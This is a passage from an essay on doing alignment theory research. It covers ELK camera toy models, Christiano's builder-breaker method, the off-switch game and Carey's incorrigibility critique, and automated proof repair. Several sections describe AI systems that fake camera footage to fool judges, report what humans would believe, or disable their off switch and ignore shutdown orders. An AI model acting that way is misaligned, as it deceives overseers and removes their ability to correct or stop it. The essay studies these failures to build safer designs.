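$$x := d \text{ OR } h, \qquad y := d \text{ OR } h.$$

Swapping $d$ and $h$ leaves both formulas unchanged, so a rule that doesn't use the names receives the same input whichever fact is the diamond. Its answer can be right under at most one naming. No such rule can pick out the diamond from these formulas, so the claim is false. The proof fails at line 2, as it did with one camera, and adding a second camera under the same hack doesn't help the rule identify the diamond.

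The colleague described this same hack at the start, but the mentee learned nothing from it then. Now it shows that knowing which cameras a fact affects is not enough to identify the fact. After such an impossibility result, Xu advises going back to the real case and asking whether the task still looks possible. If it does, the toy model must lack some structure that the real case has, and the next step is to find it.

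The mentee might add a scale under the diamond, with the reading $w := d$. This breaks the symmetry, because the hack doesn't affect the scale. But a hack that also reaches the scale restores the symmetry by making the reading $w := d$ OR $h$. The same thing happens with any number of sensors, so the missing structure probably isn't another sensor. It could be the causes of the facts. Xu considers a version in which $d$, $h_x$ and $h_y$ are all outputs of a complicated circuit. He raises this as a difficulty because the facts are no longer independent, but it could also help, since a diamond and a hack would come about in different ways.

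In another of Xu's variations, something may be blocking the cameras:

$$x := (d \text{ AND NOT } o_x) \text{ OR } h_x,$$

where $o_x$ means that something is in front of camera $x$, and likewise for $y$. In the original model, a camera that showed no diamond proved that the diamond had gone. That is no longer true, and "$x$ AND $y$" is now wrong in 11 of the 32 cases. In seven of them it misses a diamond that is there.

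tsvibt, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, suggests generalising a long way from each failure, to a claim of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then arguing against that claim. From the two cameras, a mentee might guess that no method can work if it looks only at the sensors each fact affects. The guess may well be too strong, but it is something definite to attack the next day.

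### Four modes and a three-day limit

Xu says that most of his document came out of long conversations with the alignment theorist Paul Christiano. He thinks people imagine theory as somebody sitting in a room until an insight arrives, when it is closer to experimental work. The theorist also explores data, forms hypotheses and tries to falsify them, except that the data are thought experiments, toy examples and calculations. He divides the work into four modes:

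1. Work out what should happen in real cases. For instance, what should the AI report if it models the world as a low-level physics simulation?
2. Carry those judgements over to cases simple enough to write down completely and solve by hand, such as the two cameras.
3. State a general algorithm that gets the simple cases right without treating any of them specially.
4. Look for a case where the algorithm does something unwanted.

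Work in each mode can lead the theorist back to another. Someone in the second mode can describe one situation in two equivalent ways, say as "a AND b" and as "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", and check that they want the same thing from both. In the third, theorists often discover that they solved two cases by different reasoning and can't see the connection. Xu says the fourth is generally the easiest if the theorist has a precise algorithm and knows precisely what they want from it. He advises theorists not to drop an algorithm just because it seems "intuitively broken", since most of the learning comes from stating exactly why it fails.

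In practice the modes overlap. Xu says people commonly spend a day or two mainly in one mode, but he would start to worry after about three days in only one, because the feedback comes from moving between them. A fellow who meets a mentor once a week could spend about six days polishing definitions before anyone asks for an example.

The three days are one researcher's rule of thumb, and Xu presents his whole account as one way to do one kind of research. He also writes that theorists should be able to point to concrete units of progress every few days or weeks. A commenter objects that Darwin spent about a year and a half trying to explain why species change, much of it without obvious progress. This seems a fair objection to expecting weekly progress, though a ten-week fellowship is too short for a project like Darwin's. It is a weaker objection to the three-day rule, under which people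 only have to change what they are doing. By the commenter's own account, Darwin was reading, writing and talking to breeders throughout that period.

### Proposing and breaking

Christiano's *My research methodology* describes a similar loop with a stricter standard. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm for training a safe AI and a plausible story about how it fails. He rejects the algorithm if there is any such story in which the AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. The story can be unlikely, as long as it is consistent with what he knows about the world.

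One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show and searches for plans whose predicted videos look good to human judges. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the judges do, and it finds a plan that gathers resources unnoticed and uses them to make the cameras show convincing fake scenes. Christiano doesn't know whether or when this would happen, but he sees no contradiction in the story, and that is enough for him to look for another algorithm.

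A failure story needs to be as precise as the proposal it argues against. Christiano gives one for imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that humans can understand and use to predict the same videos as the AI. In his story, the AI simulates the world atom by atom and predicts the videos directly from the simulation. A human needs all the facts about atoms to make the same predictions. Further facts, such as which atoms make up a diamond, would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out.

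Then he noticed that the story was inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. He repaired it by replacing the atom-level model with a coarser one that is still unfamiliar to humans, and the difficulty came back. If he had written only that an AI's concepts might be alien to us, he would have had no error to find or repair.

When Christiano can't think of a failure story, he fills in more details of the algorithm, because concrete algorithms are easier to break. Mentees may be tempted instead to leave an idea vague as long as no one has found a failure.

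ARC's report presents the loop as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a counterexample. ARC later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning entry didn't have to solve the whole problem, but it had to handle every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. The same standard is reasonable for a mentee's week of work.

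ARC's *ELK prize results* includes an example of the breaker's reply. A human simulator reports what a person watching the cameras would believe instead of what the AI knows. Some proposals tried to detect one with extra tasks that involve predicting humans. ARC answered with a simulator so scrambled that it would do badly on those tasks, which meant the proposals couldn't distinguish it from a direct translator.

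Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this treatment at 25–50%. He also admitted the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", since nobody has defined what makes a story plausible. The builder and breaker can therefore still disagree about whether a counterexample counts, though much less often than the mentee and the colleague could at the start.

### Precision about the wrong thing

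Some alignment theorists think the greater danger is becoming precise too soon. Alex Turner warns in *How I do research* that people who formalise their thoughts early turn their own confusion into "useless mathy sludge". Shimi calls the habit obsessive formalization, in which a researcher hurries to an ad hoc definition, feels relieved to be doing mathematics again, and studies the definition instead of the idea. He admits doing this himself in a post on goal-directedness until another theorist, John Wentworth, pointed it out.

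Wentworth's *Principles for Alignment Agency Projects* argues that most of a project's value lies in finding the right precise version of a vague concept. It warns that some people settle for an ad hoc version too early, while others never commit to one. A commenter there says the first habit can lead people to formalise whatever is easy and disregard the rest, then presume the rest is unimportant, and finally say it doesn't exist.

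tsvibt goes further, saying that researchers who discuss only nice empirical or mathematical things will be "stumbling around hopelessly under the streetlight", because minds are too big and too strange for that. The advice to beginners is to break about five complete proposals for safe AI before working on components, since otherwise they won't learn about shell games, where the hard part of the problem keeps moving to whichever component nobody is examining.

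The camera example is open to this criticism. Its formulas contain a fact, $d$, that means exactly what people mean by "the diamond is there". A real neural network may contain no such fact, in which case a mentee could solve every version of the toy problem without learning whether the AI has our concept of a diamond. Christiano accepts that real networks won't be this simple. He argues that a method which fails on simple models is unlikely to work on complicated ones, which is a reason to take failures on the toy problem seriously but not to trust successes.

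The usual reply to the critics is that a first definition is provisional. Ziming Liu, in *How to ground your ideas* (2026), writes that the first concrete version of an idea inevitably loses some information, which later versions are meant to recover. Christiano points to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories only gradually led to definitions such as semantic security (roughly, that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents). The example is encouraging, but cryptography succeeded, and people are less likely to remember fields where a bad provisional definition stuck.

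Calling a definition provisional doesn't help unless its author is willing to drop it, and Shimi says he and others get attached to any neat formalism they build. It helps to write down the informal cases first and keep them separate from the definition, so that they can be used to check whether it fails. In a comment on Shimi's post, Wentworth says he rarely expects to clarify a concept with fewer than three uses of it in mind, and compares this to triangulating a point on a map. He looks for uses that feel as different as possible.

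The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, because a mentee can describe a case precisely without defining a concept precisely. Xu wants extreme precision about a handful of cases and is content to be unsure about most of the rest. A mentee can write down the two-camera formulas on the first day without committing to any theory of knowledge. Turner's warning applies if they write that an AI knows a fact whenever some formula inside it matches that fact, because that is a theory of knowledge. How much weight to give the warning depends on the mentee. Shimi intends his version for people trained in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and he encourages readers from philosophy and the social sciences to build more mathematical models, because their suspicion of formalism already protects them from some of the traps.

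## Finding the assumption behind the failed step

When a step fails in the proof of a precise claim, the mentee has to find what the step needed but the proof didn't supply. A few routine searches each tend to reveal a different kind of hidden assumption. They are easiest to compare on a single claim, such as "an agent unsure of its goal will let a human switch it off".

This is a loose version of a theorem about a robot and a human that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved in *The Off-Switch Game*. They worried that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In their game, the agent is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off.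 Or it can switch itself off. The action has some value $U$ to the human, and being off is worth 0. The agent wants to maximise the value to the human but doesn't know $U$.

A mentee who remembers the idea but not the theorem might argue:

1. The agent wants what is best for the human, but it is unsure of its goal.
2. If it waits and she lets it go ahead, it gets exactly what acting would have given.
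3. If it waits and she switches it off, it avoids a bad action.
4. So waiting loses nothing.
5. The action might be bad, so waiting sometimes gains something.
6. So the agent waits, and lets her switch it off.

The mentee gets stuck at line 4 on trying to write it as an inequality. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets an action of value $U$ go ahead. On average, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]$ and acting is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$, so line 4 becomes

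$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] \ge \mathbb{E}[U].$$

The claim puts no condition on $\pi$, so the mentee can't derive this.

### Writing down what each line uses

The quickest search is to go through the proof and note beside each line everything it relies on.

| Line | What it uses |
|---|---|
| 2 | Waiting has no cost of its own, such as delay |
| 3 | She switches the agent off only when the action is bad |
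| 4 | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | The agent thinks the action may be bad, and she stops at least some bad actions |
| 6 | The agent picks the option it expects to be best |

The proof stops at line 4, which follows only if the human's choice tracks the action's value. The mentee assumed this at line 3 without stating it, so the note beside that line is the important one.

A word also changes meaning in the notes. In line 1 the agent is unsure of its goal, but line 5 requires it to be unsure whether this action is good. An agent that can't tell whether the action is worth 5 or 15 is unsure of its goal, but it learns nothing useful by waiting, because the action is good either way.

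This search takes a few minutes and finds assumptions the author can recognise once they look for them. It is less likely to find one that seems too obvious to write down.

### Putting numbers in

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 1 = 8 on average. If the agent waits and the human never errs, the agent gets 10 when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so waiting is worth 9 on average. All six lines of the proof hold in this example, and the mentee might conclude that the proof is fine.

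But this case includes a perfect human, so it quietly supplies the missing assumption. The numbers are more useful if the mentee also picks one for whatever the proof left open. Say that she errs with probability $p$ either way, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

$$0.9 \times 10\,(1-p) - 0.1 \times 10\,p = 9 - 10p,$$

which beats 8 only when $p$ is under 0.1.

With $p = 0.2$, waiting is worth 7 and the agent does better by acting. The mentee can now check the proof line by line on this case. The human switches the agent off 26% of the time: 18% when the action is good and 8% when it is bad. About 69% of the human's presses therefore stop a good action, so line 3 is false. The case is a counterexample to both line 3 and the claim. At $p = 0.1$, exactly half of the presses stop a good action, which is why the agent is then indifferent between waiting and acting.

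### Taking assumptions away one at a time

A single bad case shows that something is missing, but not how much each assumption contributes. To find out, the mentee can remove one assumption at a time and keep the rest.

Suppose the agent is certain the action is worth 10. Acting gives 10 and waiting gives 10 − 10$p$, so any chance of error makes waiting worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is optimal for an agent certain of the action's value only if the human is perfectly rational, so the agent has reason to tolerate her mistakes only when it is uncertain of that value.

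If the agent is unsure but the human's choice doesn't depend on the action's value, she lets it go ahead with some fixed probability $q$, and waiting is worth $8q$. That is never more than 8, however unsure the agent is, so the agent has no reason to let her switch it off.

The mentee may also have assumed that the action is good on balance. Reversing the odds makes acting worth −8, switching itself off worth 0, and waiting for a perfect human worth 1. The agent still waits, so the proof didn't depend on this assumption. It does matter when the human errs more than 10% of the time, because with the odds reversed the agent switches itself off instead of bypassing her.

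The assumption about her choice has two halves, and the mentee can remove those separately too. If she stops good actions with probability $r$ and allows bad ones with probability $s$, waiting is worth $9 - 9r - s$. Working backwards from the conclusion gives the condition the proof was missing:

$$9 - 9r - s > 8 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad 9r + s < 1.$$

Currie describes an old version of this method, analysis-synthesis, which Lakatos also discussed. The mathematician starts from the conjecture, deduces something known to be true, and then tries to reverse the argument. The extra premises needed to reverse it are often the substantial ones.

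Here, stopping good actions affects whether the agent waits for the human far more than allowing bad ones does. Stopping one good action in eight is enough to make the agent act without asking. If she never stops a good action, the agent will wait for her even if she allows nearly every bad one. It then carries out nearly all of its bad actions, so people could prove that the agent waits without making anyone safer.

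The mentee's version of *The Off-Switch Game* kept the conclusion but dropped the assumption that the human acts rationally. This is not a criticism of the paper. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the assumption, call it "strong", and spend a section on what happens when it fails. Their example is that it would be irresponsible to fit a big red off switch in a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool.

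Their analysis also shows that "tracks the action's value" is a matter of degree. When the agent's belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The subtracted term is what her interventions would lose if she made them at random, and the other term is what she gains by choosing when to intervene. The two-outcome example splits the same way. At $p = 0.2$, pressing the switch at random 26% of the time would lose 0.26 × 8 = 2.08, and she recovers only 1.08 of that by choosing when to press it. She is still more likely to allow the action when its value is higher, but not by enough to offset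 the loss.

The formula depends on assuming a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both that assumption and the original model of human error, arguing that neither is usually realistic. It shows that the agent's choice depends on just five statistics.

### Building a world where the claim fails

The searches so far cover assumptions the mentee can already name. To find others, the mentee can repair the claim, assume every stated condition holds, and try to construct a world where the conclusion is still false.

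Suppose the repaired claim requires the human to err less than 10% of the time, and she errs 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 8, so the agent should wait. But nothing in the claim limits the agent to the three options in the game. It might disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and act only if it is. If finding out is reliable, this is worth 9 minus any payoff lost in finding out, so the agent disables the switch whenever that loss is under 0.5. The agent then doesn't let the human switch it off, even though it is unsure of its goal and she meets the required standard.

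The hidden assumption here is that the human is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation in their conclusion. A mentee annotating the proof line by line could easily miss it, because it concerns what the model leaves out. It helps to give the agent something new in each attempt, such as another action, source of information or human.

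A failed attempt to build such a world is also useful. If the mentee keeps the three options and an error rate under 0.1, every attempt fails because 9 − 10$p$ > 8, and that inequality is the justification line 4 needed.

### Checking the order of quantifiers and limits

Some proofs use the right assumptions in the wrong order. Let $g$ be the probability that the action is bad, and suppose $g$ is at most one half. Acting is worth 10(1 − 2$g$) and waiting is worth 10(1 − $g$ − $p$), so the advantage of waiting is

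$$10\,(g - p).$$

The agent therefore waits only for a human who is wrong less often than its own plan is. Two readings of the mentee's claim now come apart:

- For every unsure agent, there is some error rate above zero low enough that it waits.
- There is some error rate above zero low enough that every unsure agent waits.

The first reading is true, because any $p$ below the agent's $g$ satisfies it. The second is false, because if the humans err 1% of the time, an agent whose plan is bad only 0.5% of the time will bypass them. But the second reading is closer to what a developer wants, since the same operators may have to supervise many agents, or one agent that becomes more certain as it learns.

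Limits cause the same problem. A mentee might say that the claim holds "for a nearly certain agent and a nearly perfect human". Waiting is eventually better if $p$ goes to zero while $g$ stays fixed, and acting is eventually better if $g$ goes to zero while $p$ stays fixed. When both shrink together, the result depends on which shrinks faster, so the phrase has no definite meaning.

Cauchy's theorem about limits of functions has this flaw on the usual reading. It claims that the limit of a convergent sequence of continuous functions is continuous. The functions $x, x^2, x^3, \dots$ on the interval from 0 to 1 are a counterexample, because their limit is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it is 1. For each $x$ below 1, some power brings the value under 0.01, but the first power that does so is the 44th at 0.9 and the 459th at 0.99, and no single power works for every such $x$. By Currie's account,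 Philipp Ludwig von Seidel found the missing condition, uniform convergence, by examining Cauchy's proof. This condition requires choosing the power before $x$, so the same power must work for every $x$.

It also helps to check that any limit the argument relies on exists. A mentee who wants to repair the off-switch claim might add that as the human becomes more rational, the robot learns her goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a counterexample. If the human's action is optimal under both her real goal and another one, a robot that watches the action never becomes certain of the real goal, however close she gets to perfect rationality. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on the two goals, and her action is the only best one under the real goal but one of two equally good ones under the other. If she never errs, and chooses between equally good actions with equal probability,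 seeing the action raises the robot's belief in the real goal only to two thirds.

### When the agent's own model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the agent's beliefs about $U$ are correct. Carey (2017) challenges that assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what the human values. Carey accepts that such a machine has an incentive to follow shutdown instructions when they give it information about which actions are valuable, but he asks what happens if programmers made a mistake in its code.

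In Carey's game, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52$\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. The agent thinks the two values of $\theta$ are equally likely, but the human knows which is correct and can tell the agent which action to take. With probability 0.1, however, the agent's reward function has a sign error, and the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52$\theta$, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty agent is sure that the risky action is better even though it is still unsure about $\theta$, and it ignores the human's order. This is the gap between lines 1 and 5 of the mentee's proof.

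A faulty agent meets $\theta = 1$ in 5% of games and loses 50 each time, which takes 2.5 off the average. Even with the best possible orders, the other outcomes contribute only 1.45, so the game is worth −1.05. That total would be positive if the loss were under 29, but the agent would still disobey. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no reason to obey a shutdown instruction either.

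The earlier theorems don't cover this case because they assume that the agent's beliefs about the human's reward are correct. A milder error causes a similar failure in the off-switch example. Suppose the action is bad 10% of the time but the agent thinks it is bad 0.1% of the time, and the human errs 1% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.98 and waiting 9.89, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 8 and waiting is worth 8.9.

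Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the agent to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, and the game is worth 0.9. But if the agent can avoid the situations in which the button works, the faulty version avoids them and the loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes every agent shut down, including those without the fault. Giving the agent the reward it would have received by carrying on works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it.

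He also considers another team's proposed check, in which the agent obeys at first, tests whether it can predict the human's orders, and keeps obeying if it can't. An agent whose code treats two different actions as the same will pass this test perfectly and then carry out the worse one.

Carey argues that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. He calls the theorems "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and suggests a small module that people could verify separately. He thinks it is feasible to describe such a system but doesn't describe one. His objection doesn't refute the original theorem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already left errors in the agent's model to future work and warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct. But Carey identifies an assumption that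 a mentee is unlikely to list, because "the agent's beliefs are correct" sounds more like part of the setting than a condition of the theorem.

### Programs that learn from a blocked proof

Researchers have automated this kind of diagnosis for proofs by induction. Most inductive theorem provers relied on a person to supply a missing lemma or generalise the claim. Ireland and Bundy (1996), in *Productive use of failure in inductive proof*, presented a prover that could work out the lemma or generalisation from how its proof attempt had failed.

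Proofs by induction have a predictable shape. The author proves a claim for the smallest case, then assumes it for one case (the hypothesis) and proves it for the next. The goal for the next case looks like the hypothesis with something extra in it. A technique called rippling rewrites the goal to move the extra part out of the way until the rest matches the hypothesis.

Take the claim that $a + b = b + a$, and write $S(x)$ for the number after $x$. The prover knows only the definition of addition:

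$$0 + y = y, \qquad S(x) + y = S(x + y).$$

The hypothesis is $a + b = b + a$, and the goal is the same with $S(a)$ in place of $a$:

1. The goal is $S(a) + b = b + S(a)$.
2. The definition moves $S$ outwards on the left, which gives $S(a + b) = b + S(a)$.
3. On the right, $S$ is in the second position. The definition only moves it from the first, so rippling stops.
4. The hypothesis still applies to the left side, and leaves $S(b + a) = b + S(a)$.

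The leftover equation, $b + S(a) = S(b + a)$, is the missing lemma. We can prove it by a second induction, on $b$. When $b$ is 0, both sides are $S(a)$. If it holds for $b$, then $S(b) + S(a) = S(b + S(a)) = S(S(b + a)) = S(S(b) + a)$, so it holds for $S(b)$. The base case of the original claim also needs $b + 0 = b$, which is another short induction. Johansson, Dixon and Bundy use this example in *Dynamic Rippling, Middle-Out Reasoning and Lemma Discovery* and call the method lemma calculation.

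The off-switch proof also left a statement unproved, the inequality in line 4. The leftover equation about addition is true for all numbers, so the prover can prove it and continue, but the inequality is false for some humans, so it has to become a condition of the claim, which is lemma-incorporation. A mentee can often tell which kind of statement they have by testing it on a few cases before trying to prove it. Johansson and colleagues' prover tests some of its guessed lemmas this way to discard the obviously false ones.

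A missing lemma is only one possible diagnosis. Alan Bundy's handbook chapter *The automation of proof by mathematical induction* lists four preconditions for a rippling step:

- The goal contains something extra compared with the hypothesis.
- Some known rule applies to it.
- Any condition on that rule holds.
- If the rule moves the extra part inwards, there is somewhere for it to go, such as a variable in the hypothesis that can stand for anything.

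If no rule applies, the prover looks for a new lemma. If a rule applies but the hypothesis has no place for the extra part, the prover generalises the claim. Bundy's example is an operation that moves the first item of a list to the end. Doing this as many times as the list has items returns the original list, so [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 1], then [3, 1, 2], then [1, 2, 3] again. In the induction, the first move puts an extra item at the end of the shorter list. The hypothesis covers only the shorter list, so it doesn't apply once that item is added.

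The repair is to prove a stronger claim. For any lists $l$ and $k$, if you start with $l$ followed by $k$ and move as many items as $l$ contains from the front to the back, you get $k$ followed by $l$. The extra item becomes part of $k$, and the original claim is the case where $k$ is empty. Without some further facts about joining lists, the proof of the stronger claim also gets stuck, but this time because no rule applies, so the prover looks for lemmas.

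Ireland and Bundy call these repair procedures critics. Each links a pattern of failed preconditions to a repair. Critics depend on what Ireland, in *On the Automation of Eureka Steps*, calls a strong expectation of how a proof should proceed. The program can only detect a departure from a plan it already has. A mentee working on a new definition of agency rarely has such a plan, but it may still help to write down what the goal should look like after a step before attempting it.

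### What came of it

Researchers have extended the method to other kinds of proof. Ireland's group adapted critics to find loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program repeats a loop and are needed to verify the program. In *The Productive use of Failure to Generate Witnesses from Divergent Proof Attempts*, Dennis, Bundy and Green applied the method to coinduction, which handles endless structures such as infinite data streams. The hard part is choosing a suitable relation between two structures, and they used proof attempts that ran on without finishing to suggest one.

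A later test was less encouraging about lemma speculation, the most ambitious critic, which guesses the shape of a missing lemma when rippling stops before the prover can use the hypothesis. Johansson and colleagues looked through several hundred theorems and found only 18 where it applied, seven of them already known from earlier papers. It produced a complete lemma for 11 of the 18. Speculation was rarely needed because the prover could usually still apply the hypothesis, as in the addition example, and then use the simpler method of proving whatever was left.

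They also tried generating a library of basic facts from the definitions before attempting any theorem. This could take several hours, but with the library and the simpler method, the prover proved two theorems it couldn't prove with speculation. A mentee can similarly prove a few small facts about a new definition before attempting the main claim.

Many recent systems use language models instead of hand-written critics. They often write proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof and returns an error message when one fails. *ProofSketcher* (2026) stays close to the older idea in that it classifies the first failed step as a missing lemma, a failed instantiation, an invalid rewrite or an unsatisfied precondition, and then repairs only that step. Training data for repair is scarce because most public collections of proofs leave out failed attempts. *Learning to Repair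 Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) supplies 260,000 examples, each with a faulty proof, the error messages and a correction.

Automated proof repair has had mixed results. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) describes a system for a proof checker other than Lean, in which the part that fills gaps and repairs proofs remained far less effective than intended. In *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues gave a repair model each rejected step and Lean's error message. On 1,990 theorems, the search with repairs solved up to 82 more than the same search without them, and the first repair attempt accounted for 84–96% of the gain.

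But repairs take time that the program could spend on new guesses. With five guesses at each point and up to three repairs, the search proved 34.0% of the theorems in an average of 237 seconds each. With eight guesses and no repairs, it proved 34.8% in 201 seconds. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and find repair most useful when the program can make few guesses. Almost all the gain came from fixing shallow errors in carrying out a step, and very little from fixing structural ones. The hole in the off-switch proof is structural, so these results give little reason to expect a program to repair it automatically.

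Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, separated the effect of the error message from the effect of seeing the failed proof. They gave Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose language model, four tries at each of 167 hard problems. It solved 45 when the prompt only asked for a correct proof, 33 when the prompt mentioned only that an earlier attempt had failed, and 18 when the prompt also included the failed proof. Adding the correct error message to the failed proof raised this to 40, mostly because the message helped the model correct proofs written in an outdated version of Lean's language. A specialised prover also did worse when it saw its own failed proof, and the error message didn't help it recover.

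Qwen copied the failed proof it had just seen in 17% of attempts, and the specialised prover did so in 61%. When Li and Li substituted a failed proof of a different theorem, the models almost stopped copying the original and regained most of their lost performance. An experiment on two language models can't show whether people are drawn back to their own failed arguments in the same way, but it takes a mentee very little effort to put the old page away and try the step again on a clean one.

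## Telling a flawed idea from a missing skill

A mentee who retries the step from scratch and gets stuck at the same line may conclude that the idea is wrong, or that they aren't good enough at proofs. Either may be right, but a proof can stall for at least five reasons.

| Cause | Signs | Cheapest test | Usual misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author lacks a technique | Every case the author tries works, and the step looks like something from a textbook | Ask someone which fact or method might help, then try again | The idea is wrong |
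| The claim is false | Every approach needs the same statement, which the author can't justify | Try the smallest and most extreme cases | The author should work harder |
| An assumption is missing | The step would follow from one more condition, which all the author's examples happen to meet | Add the condition, see whether the proof finishes, then look for a case without it | The whole claim is worthless |
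| The concept is wrong | A counterexample seems beside the point, or the proof is suspiciously easy | Check the definition against one clear example and one near miss | One more condition will fix it |
| The claim is true but out of reach | Small cases hold, and stronger people stop at the same line | Ask whether the claim would settle a known open problem | The claim is false, or the author is bad at proofs |

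The rows overlap. A claim with a missing assumption is usually false as stated, but it has its own row because a repaired version may still be worth proving. A proof can also succeed when the concept is wrong, as with the trivially true reading of the camera claim.

The last row is easy to overlook in alignment theory, because a claim can be an old problem in new vocabulary. Suppose a mentee wants to show that some family of plans has flaws that are quick to confirm but impossible to find quickly. A proof would also establish P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science, so it would be a mistake to blame the mentee's algebra for the failed attempt.

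It makes sense to try small cases first, since that takes minutes and a counterexample shows that the claim is false. If none turns up, the mentee can ask for a hint. If they can finish the proof once somebody names the right fact, the claim was true.

### How much one failure proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a failed attempt should shift anyone's confidence in a claim. Suppose that half of all claims like this one are false, and that a novice fails to prove 80% of the true ones. These rates are invented for illustration. The novice also fails on every false claim, since a false claim has no valid proof. Then

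$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{failure}) = \frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.8}\approx 0.56.$$

If a novice tries to prove 100 claims, half of them false, and fails on all 50 false ones and 40 of the 50 true ones, then 50 of the 90 failures involve a false claim. A failure therefore raises the probability that a claim is false from 50% to only 56%. If a stronger prover fails on just 20% of the true claims, 50 of the 60 failures involve a false claim, and the probability rises to 83%.

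The novice's failure multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the stronger prover's multiplies them by 1/0.2 = 5. Seven or eight independent novice failures would therefore be about as much evidence as one failure by the stronger prover. But novice failures are rarely independent. A second attempt by the same method adds little evidence, and eight fellows who took the same courses may all lack the same technique.

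When judging whether a claim is false, how often similar claims are false can matter more than a failed proof. Suppose four in five claims about newly written definitions are false. A claim then has an 80% chance of being false before anyone tries to prove it, and a novice's failure raises that to 83%. A mentee who concludes after a week of failed attempts that the claim is "probably false" may be right, but the failed attempts are only a small part of the reason to think so.

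Searching for a counterexample is often a better use of the time. Suppose a search would find a counterexample for 60% of false claims. Finding one proves the claim false, while finding none lowers the probability that it is false from 56% to 33%. Either result changes that probability more than the failed proof did.

### People stuck on theorems that are true

Researchers in mathematics education have measured something close to the novice's failure rate. The Mathematical Association of America's survey *What is proof and what is its role in mathematics?* describes two studies in which Keith Weber observed eight undergraduates who had completed a course in abstract algebra. He counted only cases where the student knew the facts the proof required and could write the proof when told which facts to use. In those cases, the students failed to write the proof without prompting 68% of the time.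 At that rate, a failed proof would raise the probability that a claim is false from 50% to 60%.

Their strategies were crude. To prove a statement B, they often looked for any theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A, even when A was implausible. They lacked skill in choosing among facts they already knew, a gap that a mentor cannot easily see in a list of courses.

Weber's 2001 study also compared undergraduates with doctoral students. *Teaching Proving by Coordinating Aspects of Proofs with Students' Abilities*, by Selden and Selden, gives the example of deciding whether two particular groups are isomorphic, meaning that their elements can be paired off so that the operation gives matching results in both. The undergraduates first checked whether the groups were the same size, then tried to construct a pairing and failed. The doctoral students looked for a property that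 any such pairing would preserve.

The integers and the fractions, both under addition, show why the second approach is better. We can pair them off one by one, so the size check shows no difference. But every fraction is some fraction added to itself, while the integer 1 isn't any integer added to itself. A pairing that respected addition would preserve this property, so none exists. Someone trying to construct one would have both a false claim and a missing technique, and more practice at constructing pairings wouldn't fix either.

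Some students get stuck before strategy matters. In a 1994 study, Moore followed five undergraduates through an introductory proof course. According to the MAA survey, they could sometimes state a definition but not put it in their own words or give an example. When he asked them to prove something about the concept, they didn't know how to begin.

The opposite problem is a vivid picture that doesn't match the definition. Selden and Selden work through the theorem that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous. Most people picture a continuous function as an unbroken curve, but that picture doesn't suggest a proof. The definition requires that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there is a distance $\delta$ such that moving less than $\delta$ from a point changes the sum by less than $\varepsilon$. The proof finds a distance for each function that keeps its change below $\varepsilon/2$,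 then uses the smaller of the two. Someone working from the picture may never find this short proof, even though the theorem is true.

This is a particular risk in alignment theory, where a mentee's picture of an "agent" is usually much richer than the definition they have written. For example, if the step where the proof is stuck needs the agent to have preferences, but the definition mentions only inputs and outputs, the mentee has been reasoning about the picture rather than the definition. Asking the mentee for one example built from the definition alone should expose this quickly.

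*On Similarities and Differences Between Proving and Problem Solving* (Savic, 2015) comes closest to studying a research impasse. Savic gave nine mathematicians and five graduate students a set of notes with theorems to prove, unlimited time, and pens that recorded what they wrote and said. Six mathematicians got stuck on one theorem, and only two of the students attempted it.

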